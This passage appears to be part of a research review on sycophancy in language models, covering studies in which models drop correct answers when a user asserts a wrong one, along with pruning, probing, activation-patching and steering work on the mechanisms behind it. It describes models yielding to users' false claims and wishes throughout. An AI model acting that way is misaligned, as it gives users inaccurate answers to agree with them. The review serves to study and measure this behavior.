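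Yao and colleagues measured the effect of certainty. When the user merely objected, the released assistants dropped more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. Certainty did much less to prevent changes when the user named an alternative. OLMo-2 then gave up all of its firmest answers, and Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of theirs. Only Qwen2.5 behaved more as the calculation above recommends, giving up about a quarter. The sentence naming the alternative had changed only 12 to 52 percent of answers when it came before the question. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model responding to evidence would take into account how sure it had been. Compliance does not require a user model either, since a habit of yielding to the latest message would produce it.

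In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) kept the argument fixed and changed its place in the conversation. They collected questions on which two models disagreed. In one condition, a model received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from the user. In the other, it received both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. Eight models adopted the other model's answer 56.1 percent of the time as a follow-up and 43.6 percent of the time as judges, although GPT-4o mini adopted it more often as a judge. The difference shows that the conversational setting matters, but not that the user's belief does, because the follow-up avoided phrases such as "I think" and only asked the model to assess some reasoning.

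Style had a much larger effect. A formal message that supplied only the rival answer succeeded 24.1 percent of the time, while the blunt "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5 percent of the time. Neither gives a reason for the rival answer, so a model that weighed evidence would treat them much alike. The blunt version resembles an instruction, and assistants learn to follow instructions. It usually worked even when models had first answered correctly, succeeding on 76 percent of those questions and 93 percent of the ones they had answered wrongly.

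Benchmarks that count changed answers can hide these distinctions. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their answers to mathematics and medical questions. They counted 58.19 percent of cases as sycophantic, but in three quarters of those the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. It changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66 percent of all cases. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this scoring gives the same label to yielding under pressure and accepting a valid correction.

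*SycEval* used rebuttals of four strengths, from plain contradiction to an invented citation. The invented citations produced the most changes from right to wrong answers, as would be expected if models trusted apparent evidence too much. *SycEval* also reported more sycophancy when the rebuttal came with the question than when it followed an answer (61.75 percent against 56.52 percent). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) traced most of this gap to a confound in the templates, only some of which named a target answer. In its own tests, models still gave in at every strength of rebuttal.

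### The same claim from different sources

Pushback experiments mix the user's belief with an objection, an instruction and a change of topic. To separate the user from the claim, Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a wrong option. They varied who endorsed that option but kept the option itself the same, using the wrong answer that was most plausible according to another model, Llama 3.3 70B.

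The endorsement came from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend or stranger, an expert, a textbook or similar reference, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model had called. Every kind of source moved the models toward the wrong answer. The credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the friend or stranger less often than the user. When the user reported that a tool had returned the answer, most models shifted nearly as much as when the tool returned it directly, so the content of the report seems to have mattered more than whether it came from the user or the tool.

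In another version, the prompt gave an independent source's track record as 20, 50 or 90 percent correct. Models followed the source more often as the figure rose. Shapira and colleagues also had a source, a professor, endorse one wrong option while the user endorsed another. They then swapped the two options so that neither side would benefit from having the more plausible one. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

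If a model's answers depended only on what would please the user, they would not follow a textbook that contradicts the user or vary with a stranger's record. Shapira and colleagues therefore attribute factual sycophancy to a fault in in-context updating, which is generally useful but gives too much weight to bare assertions, whether from users or others.

These experiments varied the reliability of outside sources but not of the user. This gap matters because the small models that Wang and colleagues tested were sensitive to a speaker's expertise except when the speaker was the user.

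### Who sees the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models answer differently when the user won't see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

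To check whether the models were ignoring the instructions, Shapira and colleagues added a second task to the same prompt. The model chose between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and an option that earned a fixed number of points, so the better choice depended on the audience. The models used the information about the audience in making this choice.

The result counts against the explanation that the model infers, while answering, that agreement will please this reader. It is much weaker evidence about the role of approval in training. Both prompts stated that only correctness counted, so neither gave the model a reason to please the user, even when the user was watching. Adding a condition in which the user's rating set the score would make the comparison more informative.

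Sycophancy can also persist where it is no longer rewarded. In preference training, agreeing with the person in the prompt may raise the score on average, as the modest effect in Sharma and colleagues' preference data suggests. If so, training would strengthen a general tendency to move toward the user's claim. The model would have had no reason to learn to suppress this tendency for private graders, because it seldom or never encountered them in training.

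### Sycophancy and useful updating

If sycophancy is a form of in-context updating, models that defer less to users should also learn less from good sources. Shapira and colleagues compared how often a model adopted a position from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the new position was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21 percent of the time and the source's 27 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet, but it also rejected most of the corrections it received.

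Models differ in how firmly they hold their answers, which could produce this pattern by itself. Shapira and colleagues therefore also looked at changes within each model. They added system prompts that warned against deferring to the user, and in two smaller open models they also steered the activations. The drop in deference to users correlated with the drop in deference to sources (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones), even though the warnings mentioned only the user.

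They then looked for a shared mechanism by removing part of the network. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that it learns in training. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, which is higher when the model finds a given response less likely:

predicted change in loss ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

They scored each weight by averaging this quantity over 512 examples in which the model had yielded to a user. Removing a high-scoring weight should make yielding less likely. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set to zero the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, about one in ten million of the candidates. None of the examples used to select the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

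On new questions with similar wording, pruning lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B yielded to users from 57.4 to 37.5 percent, and the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 51.3 to 29.4 percent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The pruned models performed about as well as the originals on reading, knowledge and coding tasks, and at learning new category labels from examples in the prompt.

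Pruning also weakened the models' response to reliable sources. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
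| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The proportional loss was about the same for users and for sources. Pruning also impaired useful corrections along with harmful ones, so the pruned weights clearly affect more than the model's response to the user's claims.

Finally, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only examples in which the model had followed a reliable source. Of the resulting 1,000 weights, 30.2 percent in Qwen and 38.8 percent in Llama matched the original sycophancy set. A set chosen for factual recall shared 1 percent or less. When they repeated the selection for sycophancy with fresh examples, the overlap was 70 percent in Qwen and 85 percent in Llama. The overlap between source-following and sycophancy is therefore a little under half the overlap between the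 two sycophancy sets. This is good evidence that the two behaviors share a component, though sycophancy may also have a component specific to users.

### How far the updating account reaches

The same paper contains the strongest evidence against a pure updating account. To test whether pruning generalized, Shapira and colleagues had users express a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B." A wish is no evidence that B is true, so a mechanism that responds to one does more than weigh evidence badly. Llama yielded to the wish on 57.7 percent of questions, about as often as to a stated belief, and Qwen yielded on 73.6 percent, considerably more often than to a stated belief. Pruning reduced these rates too, to 38.7 and 36.0 percent, so some of the pruned weights also support giving in to a wish.

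Wishes and beliefs do not have the same effect, however. A system prompt that asked Llama to consider whether the user's claim was correct cut yielding to wishes to 4.3 percent, but yielding to stated beliefs only to 21.8 percent. One would expect this difference if Llama also treats the user's belief as evidence.

Part of the effect may come from repetition rather than from evidence or approval, because language models tend to repeat what they have just read. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence, "One of the listed options is B." It raised the probability of B by 50 to 100 percent as much as a professor's endorsement did, and by a third to three quarters as much as "I insist the answer is B", the strongest sentence they tried. Shapira and colleagues had no such control, so repetition may explain some of the effect that users and experts have in common. It cannot explain cases in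 which a user casts doubt on the right answer without naming another. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of such doubts by only about a tenth, compared with a third for assertions of a wrong answer. In Qwen it reduced both by about 40 percent.

The models were swayed less when a professor or a stranger "insisted" on an answer than when they "said" it, but they were swayed more when the user insisted. Base models also treated first-person claims differently in this way, so preference training did not create the effect. One possible explanation is that a base model has no user. It continues a document, and the "I" who insists on B may be the same writer who fills in the answer. If so, the greater influence of first-person claims is weak evidence that the models represent somebody else's beliefs.

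Preference training seems more likely to have increased the weight that models give to attributed claims in general than to have enlarged the user's advantage. In three of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, later training raised the effect of the user's opinion to between two and four units of log-probability above that of a bare mention, but it raised the effect of a professor's statement to the same range. In the Llama family, it changed neither effect very much.

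Updating describes how a model arrives at the user's answer, while reward for approval would explain why the model gives the user's word so much weight, so both could be true of the same model. But the source experiments do show, at least for factual questions in these frontier models, that the error can occur without the user's endorsement and that this endorsement has no special authority that outweighs other evidence.

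The account is also limited to factual questions. In Llama, pruning barely changed the tendency to give overly positive feedback, which went from 49.4 to 49.9 percent. The average score for validating users in open-ended conversations fell only from 93.7 to 92.7. Qwen's feedback became slightly more positive. Shapira and colleagues accept that these behaviors may have separate causes. An assistant that praises a poem because the user wrote it is therefore still a more plausible example of accommodation than one that switches its answer to B.

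### A Bayesian baseline

To call an update excessive, one needs to know how large it should have been. *BASIL* compares a model's stated probabilities with each other, so it needs no answer key. The model estimates how likely an outcome X is, how likely some evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of X that these estimates imply:

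P*(X|E) = P(E|X) · P(X) / [P(E|X) · P(X) + P(E|not X) · (1 − P(X))]

The model also states its probability for X given E directly, under three conditions. In the first, nobody offers an opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name predicts X, and in the third, the user predicts X. The change from the first condition to the second estimates the effect of anyone's opinion. The change from the second to the third estimates the additional effect of the opinion coming from the user.

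Suppose a model assigns X a prior probability of 0.4, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives X a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57. The model outputs 0.57 when nobody offers an opinion, 0.62 when a stranger favors X, and 0.70 when the user does. In log-odds, the stranger's opinion adds about 0.20, and attributing the same opinion to the user adds a further 0.36. If nothing suggests that the user is better informed than the stranger, the second increase is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

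The comparison with P* is less decisive, because P* takes account of E but not of anyone's opinion, which amounts to assuming that the user's view is no evidence about X. If people were 1.5 times as likely to favor X when it is true as when it is false, the correct answer in the example would be 0.67, and a model's answer of 0.70 would be only slightly too high.

*BASIL* reports that a user's opinion increased the error when the model had already updated too much, and usually reduced it when the model had updated too little. The increase follows from the definitions, since raising a number that is already too high moves it further from the target. The reduction shows that a sycophantic shift can improve an answer by accident. In GPT-4o mini, the two effects nearly canceled out.

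The comparison between strangers and users is more informative. It covered conversation forecasts, moral judgments and cultural norms, where people disagree or lack information. In every model tested, attributing the opinion to the user added a statistically significant shift beyond the stranger's. This may be an underestimate, because users who mention a stranger's opinion may seem to share it. The size of the added shift varied widely between models. In GPT-4o mini, the stranger's opinion accounted for about four fifths of a total shift of 0.40, and the user's identity added 0.075, enough to move a probability from 50 to 52 percent. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stranger's opinion had a slight effect in the wrong direction, and the user's identity added 0.62, enough to move a probability from 50 to 65 percent. The updating account therefore describes GPT-4o mini well, but Llama 3.2 3B shifted almost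 entirely because the opinion was the user's.

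## Reading the user's beliefs from a model's activations

Prompt experiments compare answers, so they don't show what happens inside a model before it replies. Researchers have looked inside models for a representation of the user. The first successful searches found representations of who the user is rather than what the user thinks.

### Who the model takes the user to be

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. Few real conversations are labeled with these attributes, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat role-play thousands of conversations with users of a known type. They appended a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at the sentence's last word. These "reading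 probes" classified between 94 and 98 percent of new conversations correctly.

The appended sentence prompts the model to make a guess it might not otherwise have made. The researchers therefore also trained "control probes" at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to reply. These were slightly less accurate than the reading probes, at 91 to 96 percent. The researchers then used each kind of probe to steer the model, pushing its activations toward one type of user or another while it answered 30 questions per attribute, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which user. Steering succeeded on 93 to 100 percent of the questions with the control probes, compared with 80 to 93 percent with the reading probes. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, a model that had suggested direct flights to Hawaii replied that there were none.

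In a trial with 19 people, the probes classified users' age, gender and education correctly 78 percent of the time after six turns. When a probe is wrong about the user, it can still be right about what the model believes. One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had taken him for a woman.

A probe for wealth might respond to mentions of expensive things rather than to the user's wealth. *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) describes a check by two of the dashboard's designers, who compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car" and repeated the comparison for other makes, from Kia upward. Both sentences name the same brand, so only a representation of the user should respond mainly to the first. They presented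 the results as support for a user model. The same check would be valuable for probes of users' opinions.

### Revealed beliefs

The example of the man who got the dresses shows why a user's true attributes are the wrong labels for training a probe. Choi and colleagues instead label each conversation with the model's *revealed belief*. They add follow-up requests whose answers depend on the attribute, and a second language model judges which attribute each answer implies. For example, if the model directs someone to an office in Tokyo to renew a driver's license, it reveals a belief that the user lives in Japan. They average these judgments over several answers to get the label.

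The follow-up request can itself bias the model's guess about the user. When asked for a story about the user, Llama 3.1 nearly always made the main character female. Choi and colleagues found two requests without a strong gender bias, a Wikipedia-style information box and an obituary, and kept only the conversations in which both gave the same gender. They could not find suitable requests for other attributes in real conversations.

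To read the belief, they trained a decoder that started as a copy of the model under study. They inserted the model's activations into the copy in place of a row of meaningless tokens and asked it a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They trained the copy until its answers matched the revealed beliefs. They trained the main version on 74 attributes that a system prompt had disclosed to the model. This version received activations only from the user's message, so it could not take the answer directly from the system prompt.

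The hardest reading test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched the participant's actual gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the participants' actual gender did. One would expect this pattern if the decoder reads the model's guess about gender instead of inferring the participant's actual gender.

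But the decoder began as a copy of the same model, so it could use raw clues about the user in the activations to infer what the model would have inferred if asked, even if the model had not yet done so. Testing whether the decoded attribute controls the model's behavior helps with this problem. Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder reported a different attribute, then put them back into the model and checked its answers. With a decoder that used every layer, the model's behavior usually changed to match. With one that used a single middle layer, the behavior changed much less, although the two decoders were about equally good at reading attributes.

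The researchers also tested an intervention chosen without the decoder. They traced which neurons, the network's individual units, contributed to Llama's guess about a user's country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Increasing the activity of the French neurons made the model more likely to treat the user as French. The decoder's output also shifted towards French, although it had never been trained on such edits. This is good evidence that the model represents and uses an inferred nationality.

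Most of these attributes are demographic, and the rest include habits such as how often someone exercises. Religion comes closest to a belief, but it appears in the data as group membership. A model could represent a user as a middle-aged French archaeologist without representing what that person thinks about a disputed fact.

### Political views

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied an attribute closer to opinion. Tam trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe's score correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94.5 percent of the time. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed how it finished political sentences. It continued "Medicare for All would" with comprehensive coverage for all Americans when steered one way and a nightmare for taxpayers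 when steered the other.

Tam describes partisan bias as a property of how models encode information about their users, but the experiment involved no users. The tweets came from politicians, and the steered prompts were sentences for the model to complete. A model needs to represent partisan writing to predict text in either style, and it could do so without attributing a party to anyone it is talking to. The effect was also uneven, since even with the direction removed, the model gave "Medicare for All would" a conservative ending about a step back for patient care.

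Behavioral evidence suggests that models can infer a user's unstated views from stated ones. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user revealed views on one topic over seven turns and then asked to be placed on a political scale from 0 to 10. The systems treated those statements as signs of a wider political identity, not only as a position on the topic. This supports the claim that models can infer a user's views when asked, but it does not show that they do so unprompted or that the inference affects their other answers.

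### The path of a stated opinion

Most attempts to read sycophancy from activations have decoded the model's response to an opinion. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicted how strongly reasoning models were leaning toward the user's wrong suggestion as they worked through a problem:

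log [P(correct answer) / P(user's answer)]

A probe learns to detect whatever its labels describe. These probes detect that the model is giving in to the user, which it might do without representing what anyone believes.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the user's opinion from the model's answer in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. Their method relies on the structure of a transformer, the type of network behind these models. A transformer processes text in layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these values. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. The model computes its next word from the stream at the last token, so a user's opinion has to reach that token to affect the answer.

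They gave the model three versions of each multiple-choice question. In their example, the correct answer is D, helium.

- The *plain* prompt contains no opinion, and the model answers D.
- The *deceptive* prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen, and the model answers B.
- The *label-swapped* prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the letters, so that helium becomes B. The model again answers B, this time correctly.

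The deceptive and label-swapped prompts change the output in the same way, but only the deceptive prompt contains an opinion. Anything that matters only in the deceptive case should therefore relate to the opinion, not to choosing a letter.

The analysis covers only questions that the model answered correctly, including after swaps, and then got wrong when the user endorsed a particular wrong option. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least one wrong opinion made the model switch to a wrong answer on 32.8 percent of the questions it reliably answered correctly. When several opinions did so, Chen and colleagues used the most effective one. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how sycophancy works when it happens than of why the model kept its correct answers on the other questions.

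To trace the change, they copied the last token's activations from the plain run into one of the other runs, a layer at a time. This is called patching. Let Δ be the model's score for its plain answer minus its score for the answer it gives in the altered run. They measured

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered)

Suppose helium leads hydrogen by 4 in the plain run and trails it by 2 in the deceptive run. If patching a layer gives helium a lead of 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half. A recovery of 0 means the layer's activations at this token do not yet account for the changed answer, and 1 means they account for all of it.

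In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, where the model retrieves an answer. In the deceptive run, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so some information about the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved any answer. Chen and colleagues call this earlier step opinion registration.

An older method, the logit lens, had not detected the user's opinion at layers 12 to 16. The lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they were final and converts them into probabilities for each answer. At those layers it gives all four options roughly equal probability, because the registered opinion is not yet in the form of an answer. Using the lens, Wang and colleagues had concluded that the user's opinion became dominant at about layer 19.

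### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then patched each attention head separately. They call the ten early heads with the largest effects in the deceptive run *opinion heads*, and the ten strongest late heads *answer retrieval heads*. Late heads with large effects in the deceptive run also tended to have large effects in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85. For early heads the correlation was only 0.26, so most of their effect was specific to prompts with an opinion.

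Probes supported this division. When the user stated an opinion, the output of the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's option but not the correct one. When the user stated no opinion, it strongly encoded neither. The retrieval heads encoded whichever answer the model was about to give.

Replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output from the plain run reduced sycophantic answers in Llama from 100 percent of the selected questions to 13.5 percent. Ablating a single head, which means setting its output to zero, made the model answer correctly on up to 44 percent of the questions where the false opinion had misled it, and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6 points. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the best single head corrected only 16 and 18 percent of such answers, because more heads shared the signal.

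The prompts could have made simple copying look like recognition of the user's opinion. The user's sentence was "I believe the answer is (B)", and the researchers had started the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (", so a head that continues repeated phrases would supply B without registering an opinion. Chen and colleagues therefore had the user describe the option without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before, and none of the ten met the standard criteria for a copying head.

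The heads also transferred to free-form trivia questions, which have no answer letters to copy, and to conversations in which the user proposed another answer after the model had replied. In both cases, eight of the top ten heads were the same as in the original setting.

The heads did not transfer well to bare pushback. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the top ten heads were the same, and the heads' effects in the two settings correlated at just 0.27. Several heads that mattered only under pushback encoded the original, correct answer after the user had objected, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. The weak overlap fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models moved toward claims in their prompts but seldom gave up an answer under a bare objection. Benchmarks often count both behaviors as sycophancy, though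 the two seem to depend on largely different parts of the network.

### The user's belief, or any suggested answer

The name "opinion heads" suggests that the heads encode that the user believes B. They might encode only that B is the answer proposed in the prompt. The results described so far fit both interpretations, because in every deceptive prompt the proposed answer was also the user's.

In a supplementary experiment, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. With retrieval heads, this made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely, so these heads carry the content of an answer. Opinion heads had about a fifth of the effect, so they seem to carry a pointer, something like "the option mentioned there", which later layers use to find the option in the original prompt. Such a pointer is equally consistent with the user believing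 the option and with somebody merely mentioning it.

A second supplementary experiment favors the more modest reading. The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama's base model, which has had no training as an assistant. They removed the chat format and the words "I believe", and inserted only the statement "The answer is (B)", so the prompt didn't mention a user. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base model and in the assistant given a matching statement. Most of these heads therefore respond to such statements before the model has learned to talk to users, and they do so even when the statement isn't attributed to anyone.

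That does not rule out a later change in what the heads encode. Three controls would distinguish the two readings more directly. The sentences in the table are invented.

| What the prompt contains | If the heads encode the user's belief | If they encode any suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| "My neighbor believes the answer is B." | Little or no signal for B | The usual signal for B |
| "People tell me the answer is B, but I don't believe it." | No signal for B | A signal for B |
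| Remarks that imply the user thinks B, without stating it | A signal for B | No signal for B |

Chen and colleagues ran none of these. Their description of hydrogen comes closest to the last row, but the user stated the opinion outright and only the answer was worded indirectly. The result could also be intermediate, with the same heads carrying everyone's suggestions but carrying the user's more strongly. One would expect this from the behavior of models that follow both users and strangers but follow users more. To separate attribution from emphasis, researchers could write a prompt in which the user believes B and the neighbor believes A, then swap the two names and change nothing else.

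*BASIL* ran the neighbor control on models' answers, and its prompts could also be used with patching. Wang and colleagues compared Llama's activations for "I believe" and "they believe". At the last layer, the average activations for experts speaking in the first person and experts described in the third person were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of -0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The model clearly distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, but the sentences differ in grammar as well as in whose belief they report, and the last layer is many layers after the opinion heads.

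Shapira and colleagues found that pruning a set of weights weakened the response both to users and to reliable sources. This gives some reason to expect that the neighbor's opinion would also produce a signal, but it is not known whether those weights lie in the opinion heads.

### Whose belief it is

Language models can keep track of who believes what, at least in stories. If they could not, the more modest reading would be unsurprising. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. If she does not, the statement "the pitcher contains oat milk" is false in the story, but Noor believes it.

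The researchers trained a probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether the main character believed it. Probes on many heads could predict the truth. On most heads, probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate. The paper treats the truth in the story as the model's own belief, which is generous, since the label records only what happened. The result for the character's belief is the relevant one here, because it shows that some heads distinguish a character's mistaken belief from the facts.

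Zhu and colleagues then steered the attention heads along the direction that decoded the character's belief, which had almost no effect on the model's answers. Steering along a direction that combined "the character believes this" with "this is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered it on true-belief stories from 95 to 85 percent. Steering along random directions had little effect.

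In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the same intervention raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories that the model got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 percent. The steering seems to have made the model more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to the character, without making it much better at working out what the character had seen. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that larger models and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs substantially better, so results from these small models may understate what current systems can do.

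*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how models such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct connect a belief to its holder. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink. The model tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the character's and container's tags with the drink's tag. When asked what one character believes a container holds, the model uses the character's and container's tags to find the drink's tag, then uses that tag to retrieve the drink itself.

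Copying activations between stories provides evidence for the second lookup. In one example, the correct answer was coffee for the original story and tea for a second story. The researchers copied activations at the final token from the second story into the original. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model answered beer, the other drink in the original story. The copied activations encoded a position, and the model retrieved the drink at that position in the original story. Copying after layer 56 produced tea, because by then the model had already retrieved the drink.

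Llama's opinion heads may work in a similar way, since they too seem to carry a pointer that later layers resolve. In the stories, Prakash and colleagues also identified the tag that marks whose belief it is. Chen and colleagues have found the pointer to B but not the equivalent of this tag, which would be a link from the user to B that researchers could redirect to the neighbor without changing the text.

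A model that can form such a link may not form one for its users. The stories are about characters in the third person, and the model has to keep the characters' beliefs separate from the facts to answer questions about those beliefs. A user who asks a quiz question wants the correct answer. The model could yield to "I think it is B" just because B was mentioned, without linking that belief to the user.

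### From decoding to use, and from use to a goal

A probe can decode information that later layers don't use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first is 1 if the user favors B and -1 otherwise, and the model computes its answer from the second alone. A probe can read the user's opinion perfectly from the first number, but changing that number doesn't change the answer. Real networks carry a lot of information about their input, so cases like this should be common. The middle-layer decoder of Choi and colleagues came close to this case, since it read user attributes well but gave researchers little control over the model. The character-belief direction in the work of Zhu and colleagues also came close.

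The patching experiments do show that the model uses a signal that picks out the suggested answer. When Chen and colleagues changed the output of a few attention heads without changing the prompt, most of the sycophantic answers disappeared. For this to be evidence of a user model, someone would have to show that the signal depends on the suggestion coming from the user. Cheng and colleagues found that steering a model's broader assumptions about the user had only weak effects on factual sycophancy, which is another reason to doubt that these answers depend on a detailed picture of the person.

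Even if researchers confirmed that a model represents the user's belief and that this representation affects its answer, that would not show that the model is trying to please anyone. A model with that goal would change its answer if a different one earned approval. For example, a user might believe B but say that they are testing the assistant and will give a low rating to any answer that merely agrees with them. A model that seeks approval should then answer C. A mechanism that registers B and biases retrieval toward it would still favor B, unless another part of the network intervened. The known steps in Llama lead from the user's suggestion to the answer, and none of them has been shown to involve predicting the user's reaction.

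The comparison with the base model suggests that the mechanism began in pretraining. Text often repeats an answer it has just stated, so registering such statements helps a network predict text, even if nobody ever rates its output. Later training strengthened the early heads. The ten strongest in the assistant had an average effect of 0.116 on the recovery scale, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads that were strongest in the assistant exaggerates this difference somewhat, but the same procedure showed almost no change in the retrieval heads (0.118 and 0.117).

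Rewarding a model for agreeing with users would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary training on example conversations, which teaches a model to pay more attention to whatever the user writes. The comparison covers all of Llama's later training at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

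## Steering experiments and what a sycophancy direction represents

Steering is a less precise test than patching because it adds the same direction to the activations regardless of the prompt. Many directions can make a model more or less sycophantic, but steering that reduces agreement may not affect anything the model represents about its user.

### Building a direction from contrasting pairs

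Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced a method that many later studies have adapted. They took multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion and made two copies of each. One copy ended with the letter of the answer that matches the opinion, and the other with the letter of the answer that conflicts with it. They recorded the activations a at that letter, in one layer, and averaged the difference over N questions:

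v = (1/N) · Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, conflicting letter)]

Whatever the two copies have in common cancels out, and averaging reduces the influence of any single question. The researchers steered the model by adding αv to the activations at every position after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called this a great idea with α at 2, and warned about sugar and fat with α at -2.

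In the 13B version, the method lowered sycophancy on multiple-choice questions but did not raise it. The model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.56 when Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the vector, and 0.60 when they added it.

The user's opinion appears in both copies, so it largely cancels out too. The vector captures whatever distinguishes a matching answer from a conflicting one, which may include the match with the user's belief and anything else that tends to go with agreeing.

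Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, reversed the contrast. They kept the answer fixed and compared prompts with and without the user's stated belief, so their direction captures what the belief adds to the activations. They also subtracted it conditionally:

o′ = o − c · (o · d) · d

Here o is the output of one component of the network, d is the direction scaled to length 1, and c sets the strength. The product o · d measures how much of the direction is already present in o, so the edit barely changes o when the direction is absent. The conditional edits removed up to 90 percent of the shift that the user's belief caused, although scores on a general-knowledge test fell. This direction is closer to a representation of the user's belief than the older one. But the two prompts differ in whether they contain any opinion, so a neighbor's opinion might produce much the same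 direction.

### What a direction might encode

If subtracting a direction makes a model less likely to answer B after the user endorses B, the direction could encode any item in the table, and only the first item is a representation of the user's belief.

| What the direction might encode | What else steering should then change |
|---|---|
| The user's belief that B | Little else; a stranger's belief should keep its effect |
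| A tendency to comply | Responses to pressure from anyone |
| Agreement in general | Acceptance of true statements |
| Low confidence in the answer | Responses to any hint or objection |
| A tone or persona | The style of replies on unrelated topics |
| An answer letter | Choices on questions that contain no opinion |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that part of the apparent effect of steering on two-option questions was a push toward one answer letter. Steering only the assistant's turn removed that push and left a small effect in the expected direction in two models and no effect in a third, OLMo 3.

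*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for agreement in general by having users take both sides of each topic. Llama 3 8B tended to agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, but it agreed that the Earth is round and rejected that it is flat. Steering toward disagreement cut agreement by 89 percent on topics where the model had agreed with both sides. It also cut agreement with true statements by 14 percent, so the direction was not specific to sycophancy.

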